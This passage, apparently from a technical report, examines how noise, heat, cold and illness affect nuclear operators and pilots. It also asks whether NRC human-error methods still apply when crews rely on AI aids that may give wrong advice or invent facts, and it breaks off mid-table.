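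Studies of driving and programming suggest that the effect of a second task can be easy to overlook. David Strayer and colleagues tested voice-command systems in cars in 2015 and found that drivers could remain distracted for up to 27 seconds after they finished speaking to the system. Those systems misheard people far more often than current ones do, so the distraction may now be shorter. In early 2025 the research organisation METR gave 16 experienced programmers tasks with and without AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools but believed they had worked faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, and programming has little in common with handling an emergency. Still, operators might misjudge an AI assistant's effect in the same way, which matters if a plant plans to ask them whether it distracts them.

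Designers can also control when an assistant interrupts. In 2004 Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey found that people doing office tasks reported less annoyance and mental effort when they were interrupted between parts of a task instead of during one. An assistant linked to a computerised procedure could hold routine messages until the operator had finished the current step, but it would need a separate rule for urgent ones.

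### How noise interferes with work

Noise can prevent people from hearing something, which researchers call masking, or impair their thinking about what they have heard or seen. Masking contributed to the deadliest accident in aviation history. On 27 March 1977, in fog at Tenerife in the Canary Islands, a Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The controller was transmitting at the same moment, and the overlapping signals produced a squeal in the cockpit of a KLM aircraft that had begun its take-off. The two Boeing 747s collided and 583 people died.

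The main evidence on how noise affects thinking comes from *Noise Effects on Human Performance* (Szalma and Hancock, 2011), which reviewed 242 experiments. Overall, noise lowered performance by 0.31 standard deviations, so an average person in noise did about as well as someone at the 38th percentile in quieter conditions. The effect varied widely with the task and the type of noise.

| Task or noise | Experiments | Average effect |
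|---|---|---|
| **Visual perception** | 40 | −0.06 (possibly none) |
| **Thinking and memory** | 191 | −0.34 |
| **Movement and manual control** | 11 | −0.47 |
| **Spoken or written communication** | 17 | −0.53 |
| **Noise without speech** | 124 | −0.16 |
| **Speech** | 124 | −0.43 |

Other people's speech did more than twice as much harm as noise without words, and the gap widened when Szalma and Hancock removed extreme results. Speech that stopped and started was especially disruptive, with an effect size of −0.80. Noise also harmed accuracy much more than speed. An operator in a noisy room might therefore work at the usual pace but make more mistakes, which a supervisor who watched only the pace would miss.

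Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about why noise impairs performance. Donald Broadbent thought noise over-arouses people and narrows their attention until they miss things that matter. Christopher Poulton thought it masks the "inner speech" people use to rehearse information. Szalma and Hancock found mixed support for both theories. Their results fit better with a third, that coping with noise uses up mental capacity the task also needs. This would explain why noise hardly affects simple visual tasks.

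Loudness was a poor predictor of how much noise harmed performance. In experiments that compared noise with quiet, noise below the midpoint of 75 decibels did more harm than noise above it. This is probably because experimenters tend to play speech at conversational volume and machine noise much louder, so the comparison does not separate the effect of volume from that of content.

Half of the noise exposures also lasted no more than about a minute. These had an average effect of −0.70, compared with −0.28 for longer exposures, so people may adapt to noise, and operators who hear the same hum for years may adapt further. The psychologist Andrew Smith objected that Szalma and Hancock had left out some areas of research and that their way of dividing up the experiments had conceptual problems. They replied in *What's All the Noise?*. The figures are more reliable for ranking tasks and types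 of noise than for estimating the effect in any particular workplace.

### Control rooms, cockpits and turbine halls

The NRC's guidance on control-room design sets a limit of 65 decibels for background noise, a little louder than normal conversation. Noise in airliner cockpits is commonly between 70 and 80 decibels in cruise. In turbine halls it often exceeds 85, the level at which US employers must start a hearing-protection programme. Every 3-decibel increase doubles the sound's energy.

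The steady hum of a ventilation system or a jet probably does little to impair thinking. Experiments with continuous broadband noise between 55 and 85 decibels have found little consistent harm to attention, memory or reasoning. Talk is the bigger concern in a control room, particularly when managers and engineers crowd in during an emergency. Keeping out people who aren't needed would reduce both noise and distraction.

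For loud or sudden noise, the NRC uses a weight of 1.7 for detection and 1.15 for everything else. Szalma and Hancock found a different order, with communication suffering most and visual perception least. The detection weight makes sense if the operator has to hear an alarm. The low weight for coordination between teams is harder to justify, although an analyst can add a separate weight of 2 for teams with poor means of communication.

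The weight of 1.15 for understanding may also be low. Suppose that an operator's performance follows a normal curve and the worst 1% of attempts fail. A shift of −0.34 standard deviations, the average for thinking and memory, would raise the failure rate to about 2.3%. This conversion is crude because most experiments used people without a written procedure or a crew. Still, a small average effect can mean a large relative increase in the rare failures that safety cases assess.

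Crews guard against mishearing through three-way communication, in which one person gives an instruction, the other repeats it, and the first confirms it. The NRC's method has a weight of 10 for detection and execution when a crew doesn't check its work in ways like this, nearly six times the largest weight for noise. On these figures, a plant would gain more from enforcing such checks than from reducing noise.

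### AI that listens

A speech-driven AI tool is exposed to the same noise as the crew. In 2024, researchers at Delft University of Technology adapted OpenAI's Whisper speech-recognition model to air traffic control. The adapted model got 1.2% of words wrong in clean simulator recordings and 13.5% in recordings of real radio traffic. The real recordings also had more varied accents and phrasing, so noise doesn't explain the whole difference. Newer models are probably better, but the comparison shows why a test in a quiet office is a poor guide to how well a tool will work in a turbine hall.

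An operator who mishears a word will often ask for it again, whereas a speech-recognition tool may invent text. A 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, more often when the speaker left long pauses. A tool that logs field workers' spoken reports could therefore record a valve position that nobody mentioned. The tool could read each entry back for the worker to confirm, as in three-way communication, provided the worker could hear it.

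### Heat and cold in the laboratory

People in a hot room can lose heat only up to a certain rate. If they gain heat faster than that, their body temperature rises, and discomfort and the effort of coping take attention away from the task. Cold also distracts people, and it numbs their fingers.

In *Effects of hot and cold temperature exposure on performance*, Pilcher, Nadler and Busch (2002) combined 22 studies that compared hot or cold conditions with comfortable ones. They measured heat using wet-bulb globe temperature (WBGT), an index that accounts for humidity and radiant heat as well as air temperature.

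| Condition | Reported loss of performance |
|---|---|
| **Cold, 10°C or below** | 13.9% |
| **Cool, 10 to 18°C** | 7.8% |
| **Warm, 21 to 27°C WBGT** | 0.8% |
| **Hot, 27 to 32°C WBGT** | 7.5% |
| **Very hot, 32°C WBGT or above** | 14.9% |

Pilcher and colleagues calculated these percentages from a normal curve, so a loss of 14.9% means that an average person in the heat performs like someone at the 35th percentile at a comfortable temperature, not that errors rise by 14.9%. They also found that heat mainly harmed attention, perception and arithmetic, while cold mainly harmed reasoning, learning and memory. People who had spent more than an hour in the heat or cold before starting a task lost 18%, compared with 4% for those who started at once. An operator who begins a new diagnosis two hours after the cooling fails is closer to the first group.

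In *A Meta-Analysis of Performance Response Under Thermal Stressors*, a larger review of 49 publications, Hancock, Ross and Szalma (2007) found that heat reduced performance by an average of 0.29 standard deviations and cold by 0.26. The earlier review found the same effect for cold but only 0.15 for heat. They thought the difference probably came from the range of studies covered and the methods of analysis. Across heat and cold together, perception suffered most (a reduction of 0.92), followed by manual control (0.46) and thinking (0.18). Noise, by contrast, barely affected visual perception.

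Hancock and colleagues also tested a physiological threshold, an "effective temperature" of 29.4°C (equivalent to 30.8°C WBGT), at which the body can no longer shed heat as fast as it gains it. Average performance was almost the same above and below this threshold. After the researchers removed extreme results, however, the harm to performance was about twice as large above the threshold as below it. The results also varied almost three times as much above the threshold. The researchers treat growing variation as a warning that performance is becoming unstable, so the average understates the danger to the crews that heat affects most.

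One of the most extreme results came from Norman Mackworth, who in 1946 asked trained wireless operators to take down Morse code in the heat. They made about 12 mistakes an hour at an effective temperature of 26°C, fewer than 20 at 33°C and about 95 at 36°C. The most skilled operators deteriorated least, which is encouraging for licensed crews. But the sharp rise in mistakes above 33°C suggests that an operator who is coping well at one temperature may fail badly a few degrees higher.

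### When a control room gets hot

Control rooms are normally air-conditioned, so heat becomes a problem only when the ventilation fails. The most serious case is a station blackout, in which a plant loses both its grid supply and its emergency generators. The fans and chillers stop, but people and battery-powered electronics keep warming the room.

US industry guidance treats 43°C at about 30% humidity as tolerable for four hours of light work. With the conversion that Pilcher and colleagues used, that is roughly 33°C WBGT, in their hottest category. People can work in such a room, but the experiments suggest that they will monitor less well. The NRC's weights for heat above 33°C are only 1.15 for detection and 1.5 for execution, and they don't increase with further heat. Mackworth's results suggest that a single weight can't represent both 34°C and 43°C.

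Plants respond to heat by opening doors and equipment cabinets and bringing in portable fans. Electronics also fail in the heat, and an AI aid that runs on ordinary servers would lose its power or cooling in a blackout. A plant shouldn't count on such an aid to make up for a crew that monitors less well in the heat.

### Staff outside the control room

Field staff do not have this protection. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, US plants bought portable pumps and generators that workers must move into place and connect by hand, possibly during the storm or flood that caused the emergency. At Fukushima, workers entered dark, hot and radioactive buildings to try to open vent valves.

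The NRC's 2020 *Effects of Environmental Conditions on Manual Actions for Flood Protection and Mitigation* examines this kind of work using flood inspections at 60 nuclear sites. It lists conditions that can slow a task, cause errors or make the task impossible, including heat, cold, noise, vibration, poor light, wind and moving water. It focuses on the extra time, which matters most when a crew has little time to spare before its deadline.

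In the NRC's method, cold increases errors more than any other environmental factor. Extreme cold multiplies execution errors by 2 for operating instruments, 5 for heavy physical work and 20 for precise work, such as connecting hoses to a portable pump or clearing air from it. Gloves keep the hands warm, but heavy ones themselves multiply errors by 1.5 because they make fingers clumsy. Plants can avoid part of the problem by using large, simple hose couplings and moving equipment before a storm arrives.

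### Does it make sense to add the effects together?

Real emergencies combine these conditions. Suppose a worker in heavy gloves has to connect a pump on icy ground, in extreme cold and poor light. The four weights for execution are 1.5, 1.5, 20 and 2. The NRC's formula starts at 1 and adds the amount by which each weight exceeds 1, which makes an error 22 times as likely. Multiplying the weights instead would make it 90 times as likely. With a base probability of 1 in 1,000, the worker would fail about 2% of the time under the NRC's formula and 9% if the weights were multiplied.

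Experiments don't consistently support either approach. In 1963 Robert Wilkinson found that loud noise partly cancelled the effect of sleep loss, apparently because it kept tired people awake, so adding the two harms would have overestimated the damage. In 1971 Walter Grether and colleagues exposed people to heat, noise and vibration together and found no clear sign that the combination was worse than the most harmful one alone.

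The theory that Szalma and Hancock favour suggests the opposite for severe conditions. It predicts that people cope with a wide range of stress by trying harder, until they have no spare capacity and their performance drops suddenly. Two moderate stressors might therefore do great harm together even if each does little alone. Laboratory studies are unlikely to settle this, because ethics committees no longer readily allow researchers to push volunteers to the point of failure.

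Heat and noise may first impair the task that people treat as less important. In 1978 Paul Bell had students follow a moving target while processing numbers. Heat and noise worsened their performance on the second task but largely not on the main one. For a crew working with an AI aid, running the plant would be the main task, and checking the aid's answers could easily become the second.

The NRC has gathered some data on combinations of conditions, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021) present in a separate table in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*. But the agency's method still adds the weights of the individual conditions.

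Adding is a reasonable default when the weights are small, because it gives nearly the same result as multiplying. Two weights of 1.15 produce 1.30 by adding and 1.32 by multiplying. Adding is much harder to defend for the worker at the frozen pump, where the choice of formula changes the result fourfold. In that case, an analyst could report both figures and check whether the plant is still safe enough with the higher one.

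## What happens to safety when an operator is ill?

Illness can stop operators from working or slow them down while they continue to work. If a pilot has a heart attack, the other pilot can see it and take over, but a pilot with influenza may work a whole day without anyone noticing a difference. Researchers have counted cases of sudden incapacitation in pilots for decades, but they have rarely measured how minor illness, which is far more common, affects operators at work.

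### How often airline pilots become incapacitated

*In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) covers cases from US airlines between 1993 and 1998. It counts pilots as incapacitated if they could do none of the job, and as impaired if they could still do part of it. It found 39 incapacitations in about 86 million flight hours, or one every 2.2 million hours, and 11 impairments.

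None of the 39 incapacitations led to an accident, although four of the pilots died. With so few cases, the true accident rate for such events could be as high as about 7%. Some of the flights came close to an accident. During one approach, a first officer had a seizure, pushed the rudder pedal fully forward and slumped over the controls. The aircraft had descended to 1,000 feet before flight attendants pulled him away and the captain recovered it.

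Both accidents in the data involved impaired pilots. One captain misjudged his height because his contact lenses corrected each eye for a different distance, and an exhausted cargo crew stalled on approach. In both cases the pilots probably didn't realise how badly they were performing, though none of them was ill in the ordinary sense. DeJohn and colleagues suspect that many impairments go unreported, since they expect impairments to be at least as common as incapacitations.

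Pilot illness had worse consequences in earlier decades. DeJohn and colleagues cite a review of 17 airline pilots who died on duty between 1961 and 1968, in which five of the deaths led to accidents that killed 148 people. In June 1972 a British European Airways Trident stalled after take-off and crashed at Staines, near London, killing all 118 people on board. The public inquiry concluded that a heart condition had impaired the captain's concentration and judgement, and criticised the lack of training in recognising subtle incapacitation. Airline pilots now have to practise taking over from an incapacitated colleague.

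### The 1% rule

Many regulators use the 1% rule to decide whether a pilot with a medical condition may fly. An airline pilot meets it if the chance of sudden incapacitation over the next year is no more than 1%. The International Civil Aviation Organization endorses the rule. Canada accepts 2%, and the FAA had not adopted the rule by 2023, according to *Refreshing the “1% Rule” as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level* (Greenhaw and Tvaryanas, 2023).

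The rule borrows its target from engineering. *Return to flying after coronary artery disease* explains that the aim is at most one fatal accident from all causes in 10 million flying hours, with pilot incapacitation allowed to cause a hundredth of these. That leaves one accident in a billion hours. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

*A* = *n* × *s* × *q*

Here *n* is the chance per hour that a pilot becomes incapacitated, *s* is the share of the flight in which this is dangerous, and *q* is the chance that the other pilot then fails to take over. *A* is the number of fatal accidents per hour. The rule rounds the 8,760 hours in a year to 10,000, so a 1% annual risk becomes one in a million per hour. Slides from the UK CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, show that the original version assumed a one-hour flight with three critical minutes at each end.

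| | Original rule | FAA researchers' update | No second pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incapacitations per million hours (*n*)** | 1 | 1.17 | 1 |
| **Share of the flight that is critical (*s*)** | 10% | 3% | 100% |
| **Chance that nobody takes over (*q*)** | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| **Fatal accidents per billion hours (*A*)** | 1 | 0.35 | 1,000 |

The last column shows how much the rule depends on the second pilot. Without one, the risk is 1,000 times the target. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), a paper from ALPA, the US airline pilots' union, gives the same factor. A factor of 100 comes from having no other pilot to take over during the critical minutes. The other factor of ten arises because incapacitation in cruise can reasonably be treated as harmless only if somebody else can fly.

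A pilot flying alone would need an annual risk of about 0.001% to meet the same target. *Endogenous Risk Factors of Cardiovascular Diseases (CVDs) in Military Professionals* gives a measured rate of about 0.25% a year, 250 times that level. It also reports that heart attacks caused half of Australia's fatal accidents from medical events between 1973 and 2006, and that the pilots in the fatal accidents were flying alone. Medical screening can't reduce the risk 250-fold. DeJohn, Mills and colleagues compared incapacitated pilots with others in *Cardiac inflight incapacitations of U.S. airline pilots* and found that known heart conditions did not reliably identify who would become incapacitated. Proposals to remove the second pilot would therefore need another way to take control when the remaining pilot is incapacitated.

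The 1% value for *q* is also uncertain. It comes from simulator exercises that Peter Chapman published in 1984, in which one pilot pretended to become incapacitated at a critical moment. Observers judged that two of 800 exercises, or 1 in 400, would have ended in an accident. The rule uses 1 in 100 because the crews knew that somebody would become incapacitated. But in another 500 exercises, the aircraft also had a major fault, and eight, or 1.6%, would have ended in an accident. That rate is high enough to miss the target under the original rule. In a separate simulator study of subtle incapacitation, crews took an average of 1.5 minutes to notice the problem, and a quarter of the sessions ended in a crash.

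Control rooms rely on colleagues in a similar way. The NRC can license a reactor operator who has a medical condition but require another qualified person to be present. Standard US plant rules let a crew fall below its minimum size for up to two hours after an unexpected absence, provided the plant acts at once to find a replacement. There appears to be no published incapacitation rate for reactor operators to compare with the rate for pilots.

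### A button that lands the aircraft

Some smaller aircraft now have an automatic substitute for the second pilot. Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, radios controllers in a synthetic voice, lands and shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, and it starts automatically if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, but only one activation in a real emergency had been recorded (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

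That activation took place over Colorado on 20 December 2025, and neither pilot was incapacitated. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes how a turboprop with two pilots on board lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland took control as designed. They chose to leave it on and monitored it because of icing, cloud and mountains. Autoland landed the aircraft safely, but it had broadcast to controllers that the pilot was incapacitated.

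The flight shows that the system can complete a landing outside a test programme, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often it would fail, and the two pilots were ready to take over if it did. In an aircraft without Autoland, a passenger may have to land. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that this happened in 2024, after the pilot of a King Air C90A suffered a fatal cardiac arrest. Airliners have long been able to land automatically in fog, but a pilot normally has to set up the approach.

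Autoland infers incapacitation from how the pilot and aircraft behave. A system that monitored the pilot's body might detect a decline earlier, but *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* reports that aviation has no certification standards or industry guidelines for such systems.

### Colds and influenza in the laboratory

*The effects of experimentally induced respiratory virus infections on performance*, by the psychologist Andrew Smith, Tyrrell and colleagues (1988), tested volunteers who had agreed to be infected with a virus. Influenza made people worse at searching for visual targets but did not affect a simple movement task, while colds impaired the movement task but not the search. Influenza impaired searching even in infected volunteers who had no significant symptoms, so an operator could be affected without feeling ill.

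*Effect of influenza B virus on human performance* (Smith, Thomas and colleagues, 1993) found that influenza also slowed reactions to signals that arrived at irregular intervals. Alarms are similarly irregular, though they usually last longer than laboratory signals.

Later studies examined colds that people caught naturally. Smith (2025), in *Effects of Mild Upper Respiratory Tract Illnesses and Increased Noradrenaline*, tested 81 male students, of whom 17 developed a cold within ten weeks. Those with colds reacted more slowly but were just as accurate. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, 47 people who caught colds responded faster than 54 healthy people but made more mistakes. This disagreement matters because extra mistakes by an operator are usually more serious than a delay of a fraction of a second.

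Smith also reports that caffeine removes many of the impairments, but that stress, fatigue and alcohol affect people more when they have a cold. This suggests that a cold would do more harm on a night shift or in an emergency than in a quiet laboratory. Medicines can also impair people. In a 2014 study of pilots who had died in crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the most common potentially impairing drug was diphenhydramine, a sedating antihistamine in many cold and sleep remedies. The FAA tells pilots to wait 60 hours after taking it before flying.

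### COVID-19 and thinking

Research on COVID-19 used far larger samples. Hampshire, Azor and colleagues (2024), in *Cognition and Memory Following COVID-19 in a Large Community Sample*, invited 800,000 adults in England to take eight online tests of memory, reasoning and related skills, and 112,964 completed them all. People who had recovered from mild COVID-19 scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than people with no confirmed infection, or about 3 IQ points. The gap was 0.42 for people whose symptoms had continued for at least 12 weeks, and 0.63 for those who had needed intensive care.

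Scores also depended on the virus variant. People who had recovered within four weeks scored 0.12 lower if they caught the original virus or the Alpha variant, but no lower if they caught Omicron. An operator who recovers quickly from Omicron may therefore have no lasting loss.

Hampshire and colleagues had no test scores from before the infections, so some of the difference may have existed already. Studies that tracked people over time found less of a difference. In *COVID-19 and Cognitive Change in a Community-Based Cohort*, older Americans who had COVID-19 declined faster than uninfected people only if they went to hospital. *COVID-19 Pandemic–Related Exposures and Cognitive Function in Middle-Aged Women* found no statistically significant loss after infection, but its estimate, though imprecise, was a loss equivalent to about three years of ageing.

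All these results come from students, volunteers and the general public. Airline data show how often pilots collapse, but no published experiment appears to have compared how licensed crews perform on a full-scale simulator with and without a cold. Such a test would be easy to start, because plants already record simulator sessions and could ask operators about their symptoms beforehand.

### One weight for every illness

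The scarcity of evidence also affects risk analysis. The NRC method has a single item for ill health and other physical stress, with weights of 1.1 to 1.25. On its own, this item raises the crew's chance of failure in the earlier worked example only from 2.2% to 2.4%. HEART's penalty is about as small. SPAR-H applies a much larger factor of 5 for degraded fitness and assumes that an unfit operator is certain to fail.

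The crude conversion used for noise suggests that the NRC's weights are low for some illnesses. If the worst 1% of attempts normally fail, a drop of 0.23 standard deviations raises the failure rate to about 1.8%, and a drop of 0.42 raises it to 2.8%. With a weight of 1.8 on every function, the example crew's chance of failure would be 3.9%. But the conversion gives no increase for someone who recovered quickly from Omicron. Smith's experiments also suggest that influenza should have its largest weight on detection and a cold should have its largest on execution, but the NRC's item does not distinguish between the two illnesses.

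### Why operators work while ill or hide a condition

Operators who report an illness may lose pay, or even their careers if the condition is serious. US federal law generally doesn't require private employers to provide paid sick leave. Short staffing adds to the pressure to work while ill, because a control room needs a minimum crew and a colleague may have to give up a day off. Filippa Johansson and Marika Melin reported in 2018 that more than half of the Swedish airline pilots they surveyed had, in the previous year, flown when they were sick and should have stayed at home.

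Pilots have a strong reason to stay silent about illness because they could lose their medical certificate. *The case for change* lists mental health and heart problems among the main reasons professional pilots lose their licences. It also cites anonymous surveys in which 12.6% and 17.6% of pilots screened positive for depression. In a survey of 3,765 pilots published by William Hoffman and colleagues in 2022, 56% had avoided medical care at some point because they feared losing their certificate, and about 27% had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire. Pilots with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but even half that rate would undermine the 1% rule, since doctors can't estimate the risk from a condition they don't know about.

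On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Doctors had declared him unfit to work, but he hid this from the airline. French investigators thought he hid it partly because he feared losing his right to fly and the income that came with it. The 1% rule depends on a second pilot being able to take over, but the captain could not get back to the controls.

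Regulators have since tried to make disclosure less risky for pilots. The FAA has let pilots fly on certain antidepressants since 2010 and has gradually extended the list. In April 2024 its advisory committee on mental health made 24 recommendations, including easier rules on reporting talking therapy and a way to disclose previously hidden conditions without punishment. A bill that would make the FAA act on the committee's work passed the House of Representatives in September 2025. Repeating Hoffman's survey would help show whether pilots trust these changes.

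US nuclear plants rely less on self-reporting. They train staff to watch colleagues for signs of impairment, and they must tell the NRC within 30 days of learning that a licensed operator has a permanent condition that breaches the medical standard. A colleague may notice slurred speech or unusual behaviour, but is much less likely to notice chest pain that an operator chooses not to mention.

### Longer shifts during the pandemic

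An infectious illness can keep several operators off work at once, so a plant can't treat their absences as independent. In March 2020 the NRC offered reactors temporary exemptions from its work-hour limits in case COVID-19 left them short of staff. Plants could schedule operators for up to 86 hours in seven days instead of 72. They could also schedule up to 14 consecutive 12-hour shifts, which is 84 hours a week, the same as the panel operator worked at Texas City. Operators still had to get 10 hours off between shifts and six days off in every 30.

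Under these exemptions, operators who cover for sick colleagues could become fatigued. By the NRC's weights, a sleep-deprived crew fails 2.7% of the time and an ill one 2.4%, so replacing sick operators with exhausted ones would slightly increase the risk. That comparison leaves out the chance that a sick operator infects the rest of the crew, which is a good reason to send the operator home anyway. It also depends on an illness weight that is partly a placeholder.

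The NRC also let some plants postpone operators' requalification tests and routine medical examinations. This limited contact between staff, but it delayed two checks that might have caught an operator whose performance or health was declining. In spring 2020, New York's grid operator housed more than 30 volunteers at its control centres, away from their families, to keep the virus out.

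## Do the methods for predicting human error still hold when operators work with AI?

The NRC's weights for illness, fatigue and noise are based on data about people who read instruments, followed procedures and talked to colleagues but had no AI adviser. An analyst assessing a crew with an AI adviser also needs to know how often the AI is wrong and how often the crew fails when the AI is wrong. No published study appears to report either rate for a reactor control room.

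### How often is the AI wrong?

In 2024, CNSC, ONR and NRC knew of no way to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. They also thought that testing alone could not give significant assurance for most AI systems, because the systems are too complex. A model that keeps learning can also change after it passes the test.

The position had changed little by mid-2026. Many models output a confidence value with each answer. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's nuclear regulator, treats these values as approximations at best and advises against using them as probabilities or in reliability calculations. On that advice, 98% confidence should not be read as a 2% failure rate. The value usually comes from the model itself, so whatever causes the model to make an error can also distort the value.

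Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes measuring failure rates directly for neural networks that have stopped learning. Engineers would divide the inputs into narrow ranges, run many tests in each and fit a probability distribution to the failures. His example table lists three temperature ranges, with the columns for test cycles and results left empty.

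This could work for a small controller with a few measured inputs, such as one that controls the level of a tank. Bye points out that engineers can check some machine-learning models much like ordinary software, because the same input gives the same output. The number of tests needed still grows quickly as the claimed failure rate falls. About 300 tests without a failure support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100, at 95% confidence, while a claim of fewer than 1 in a million needs about 3 million. The test conditions also have to resemble those in which the plant will rely on the model.

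A language model that answers free-text questions has no short list of input ranges to test. The regulators' 2024 statement still appears to hold for such models.

### Bye's case for keeping the methods

Bye thinks analysts can keep using their current methods for predicting human error. Most modern methods start from what the person has to do, which he argues matters more than how engineers built the technology. He accepts that digital controls and automation may have created new ways to fail, but suggests that AI may not add any others.

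The feed-and-bleed example supports him. If an AI filter hides the low water level in the steam generators, the crew fails at detection. If the AI wrongly reports that feedwater is recovering, the crew fails at understanding, and if it recommends waiting, the crew may fail at the decision. If it tells the crew to open the wrong valve, they fail at execution. The NRC's method already has a category for each of these errors, and an analyst would use the same categories to classify the effects of a broken gauge or a bad procedure.

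But analysts can classify an error without knowing how probable it is. They had this problem when computer screens replaced dials and switches. Frazer Nash's *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), another review for the British regulator, found that companies typically based their claims about operators on methods older than computer interfaces. Work for the regulator's predecessor about a decade earlier had shown that such methods can be poor at estimating the probability of errors operators make when using computers.

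One experiment in the review suggests which parts of a method carry over. In 2014 Liu and Li had students follow simplified emergency procedures on a three-screen simulator and compared their errors with the predictions of SPAR-H, the NRC's older method. SPAR-H predicted too few errors, as one might expect with students, but it was about right on how much experience and stress changed the error rate. It was less accurate for time pressure and complexity, whose effects depended on each other.

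Xiao and colleagues cite studies in which the reported percentage of human error incidents fell from 49% to 41% after control rooms changed from analogue to digital equipment. They also describe new errors, such as getting lost between screens or confusing one operating mode with another. A plant's overall record on human error can therefore improve while the analyst's list of likely errors goes out of date.

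Frazer Nash concluded that methods for quantifying errors of thinking were not yet fully developed. Until they are, a safety case has to rely more on evidence that the designers looked for likely errors and removed them. The same advice applies to AI aids, but the risk equation still lacks a reliable value for crew error.

### Errors that AI advice might add

Critics of Bye's view can point to three errors: following wrong advice, rejecting correct advice and accepting facts that a language model has invented.

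Following wrong advice fits the NRC's method fairly well. Its tables have entries for misleading information and for people biased towards a wrong strategy. The second entry is relevant to what Stein calls hypothesis narrowing, where people search less widely for other explanations once a system has named a likely one. The base error probability for that entry is only 0.026 each for understanding and decision. That looks low compared with the student experiment described earlier, in which participants followed about 65% of an aid's wrong instructions, but a joystick task is a poor guide to how a licensed crew would behave.

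Rejecting correct advice is harder to classify. The nearest entry is for conflicting goals, where the NRC suggests a base value of 0.14 for crews that hesitate over feed-and-bleed. But distrust of an AI aid depends largely on its record of false alarms, and the entry provides no way to distinguish one false alarm from fifty.

Facts invented by a language model cause the most trouble for the analyst. Bye separates language models from other machine learning because they can hallucinate. To the crew, an invented valve position is still inaccurate information, so Bye's argument holds in that narrow sense. But the analyst can't describe every situation the crew might face, because nobody can list everything a language model might invent. With a level gauge, engineers can list the failures, such as sticking, drifting or reading zero, and work out what the crew would see in each case.

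AI also gives operators an extra task. Adelard expects them to act as "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose the AI's faults as they emerge. An analyst could add this to the NRC's method as a separate critical task. In that method, the base probability of missing a problem is 0.05 when people have to search for it without an alarm or instruction pointing to it, and 0.1 when they have only their own experience to go on. If these probabilities apply to AI faults, even a crew that supervised carefully might miss 5% to 10% of those that trigger no alarm.

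Some researchers start from the interaction instead of the person. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) presents a way to study, early in a design, how failures affect the exchanges between people and autonomous components. This could reveal problems that a list of human errors would miss. But the method does not yet include a human-factors perspective, and it identifies possible failures without estimating their probabilities.

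Bye is probably right that the broad categories of human error still apply, but his argument gives no reason to think the old error probabilities do.

### A wrong diagnosis in the worked example

The rested, well-trained crew in the earlier example had a failure probability of 0.022. Suppose its AI aid wrongly reports that feedwater is coming back. The NRC's base values for misleading information, applied earlier to the 737 MAX and Texas City crews, are 0.3 for both understanding and the decision. They are only illustrative here, because the NRC did not make its tables for AI advice.

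The crew already had a 0.01 chance of failing at understanding for other reasons. Combining the two gives 1 − (0.99 × 0.7), or 0.307, and the decision comes out the same. Detection and execution stay at 0.001 each:

*p*ₕ = 1 − (0.999 × 0.693 × 0.693 × 0.999) ≈ 0.52

The crew would fail about half the time. The result is similar with the agency's own feed-and-bleed figure, which the same change raises from 0.0082 to about 0.55.

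How the analyst describes the AI's output matters far more. The tables include several descriptions of unreliable information, and more than one could fit the same aid.

| Description of the information | Base value for understanding and for decision | Crew's chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable and complete** | None added | 0.022 |
| **Temporarily unreliable at times, and the crew knows it** | 0.01 | 0.04 |
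| **Possibly unreliable, and the crew will probably recognise this** | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| **Highly uncertain** | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| **Misleading or inaccurate** | 0.3 | 0.52 |

A crew that regularly practises with false AI answers might belong in the second or third row, while a crew that has seen only correct answers for five years might belong in the last. The calculated risk would then differ by a factor of four to thirteen, even if both control rooms used the same AI.

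These figures apply only when the AI is wrong, so the analyst also has to count the occasions when it helps. If *e* is the chance that the AI is wrong in this kind of emergency, the crew's overall chance of failure is:

*p*ₕ = (1 − *e*) × *p*₁ + *e* × *p*₂

Here *p*₁ is the crew's chance of failure with correct advice and *p*₂ its chance with wrong advice. Suppose correct advice halves the original figure of 0.022 to 0.011, and wrong advice raises it to 0.52. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time then lowers the overall chance of failure to 0.016. An AI that is wrong 6% of the time, which an AI engineer might consider good performance, raises it to about 0.042, nearly twice the original figure.

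With these invented figures, the break-even point is an AI error rate of about 1 in 46. If training reduced the crew's failure rate when the AI's advice is wrong to 0.12, the break-even point would rise to about 1 in 10. Training the crew to catch errors would therefore help as much as cutting the AI's error rate by a factor of nearly five.

The value of *e* has to be based on how the model performs in emergencies. A model that is right 99% of the time in normal operation might be right only 80% of the time after a pipe break, and the crew's overall chance of failure would then be about 0.11.

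### When the AI and the operator miss the same fault

The earlier warning about treating two human failures as independent also applies when a plant counts its AI and its operator as two layers of protection. If each misses 1 fault in 100, both will miss only 1 in 10,000, provided the operator searches just as well when the AI raises no alarm. An operator who relies on the AI to raise the alarm will miss nearly everything it misses, so the combined miss rate stays close to 1 in 100.

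The proper calculation multiplies the AI's miss rate by the operator's miss rate *for the faults that the AI missed*. THERP's formulas for dependence between one human task and the next give an idea of the range:

| Dependence of operator on AI | Operator's chance of missing a fault the AI missed | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
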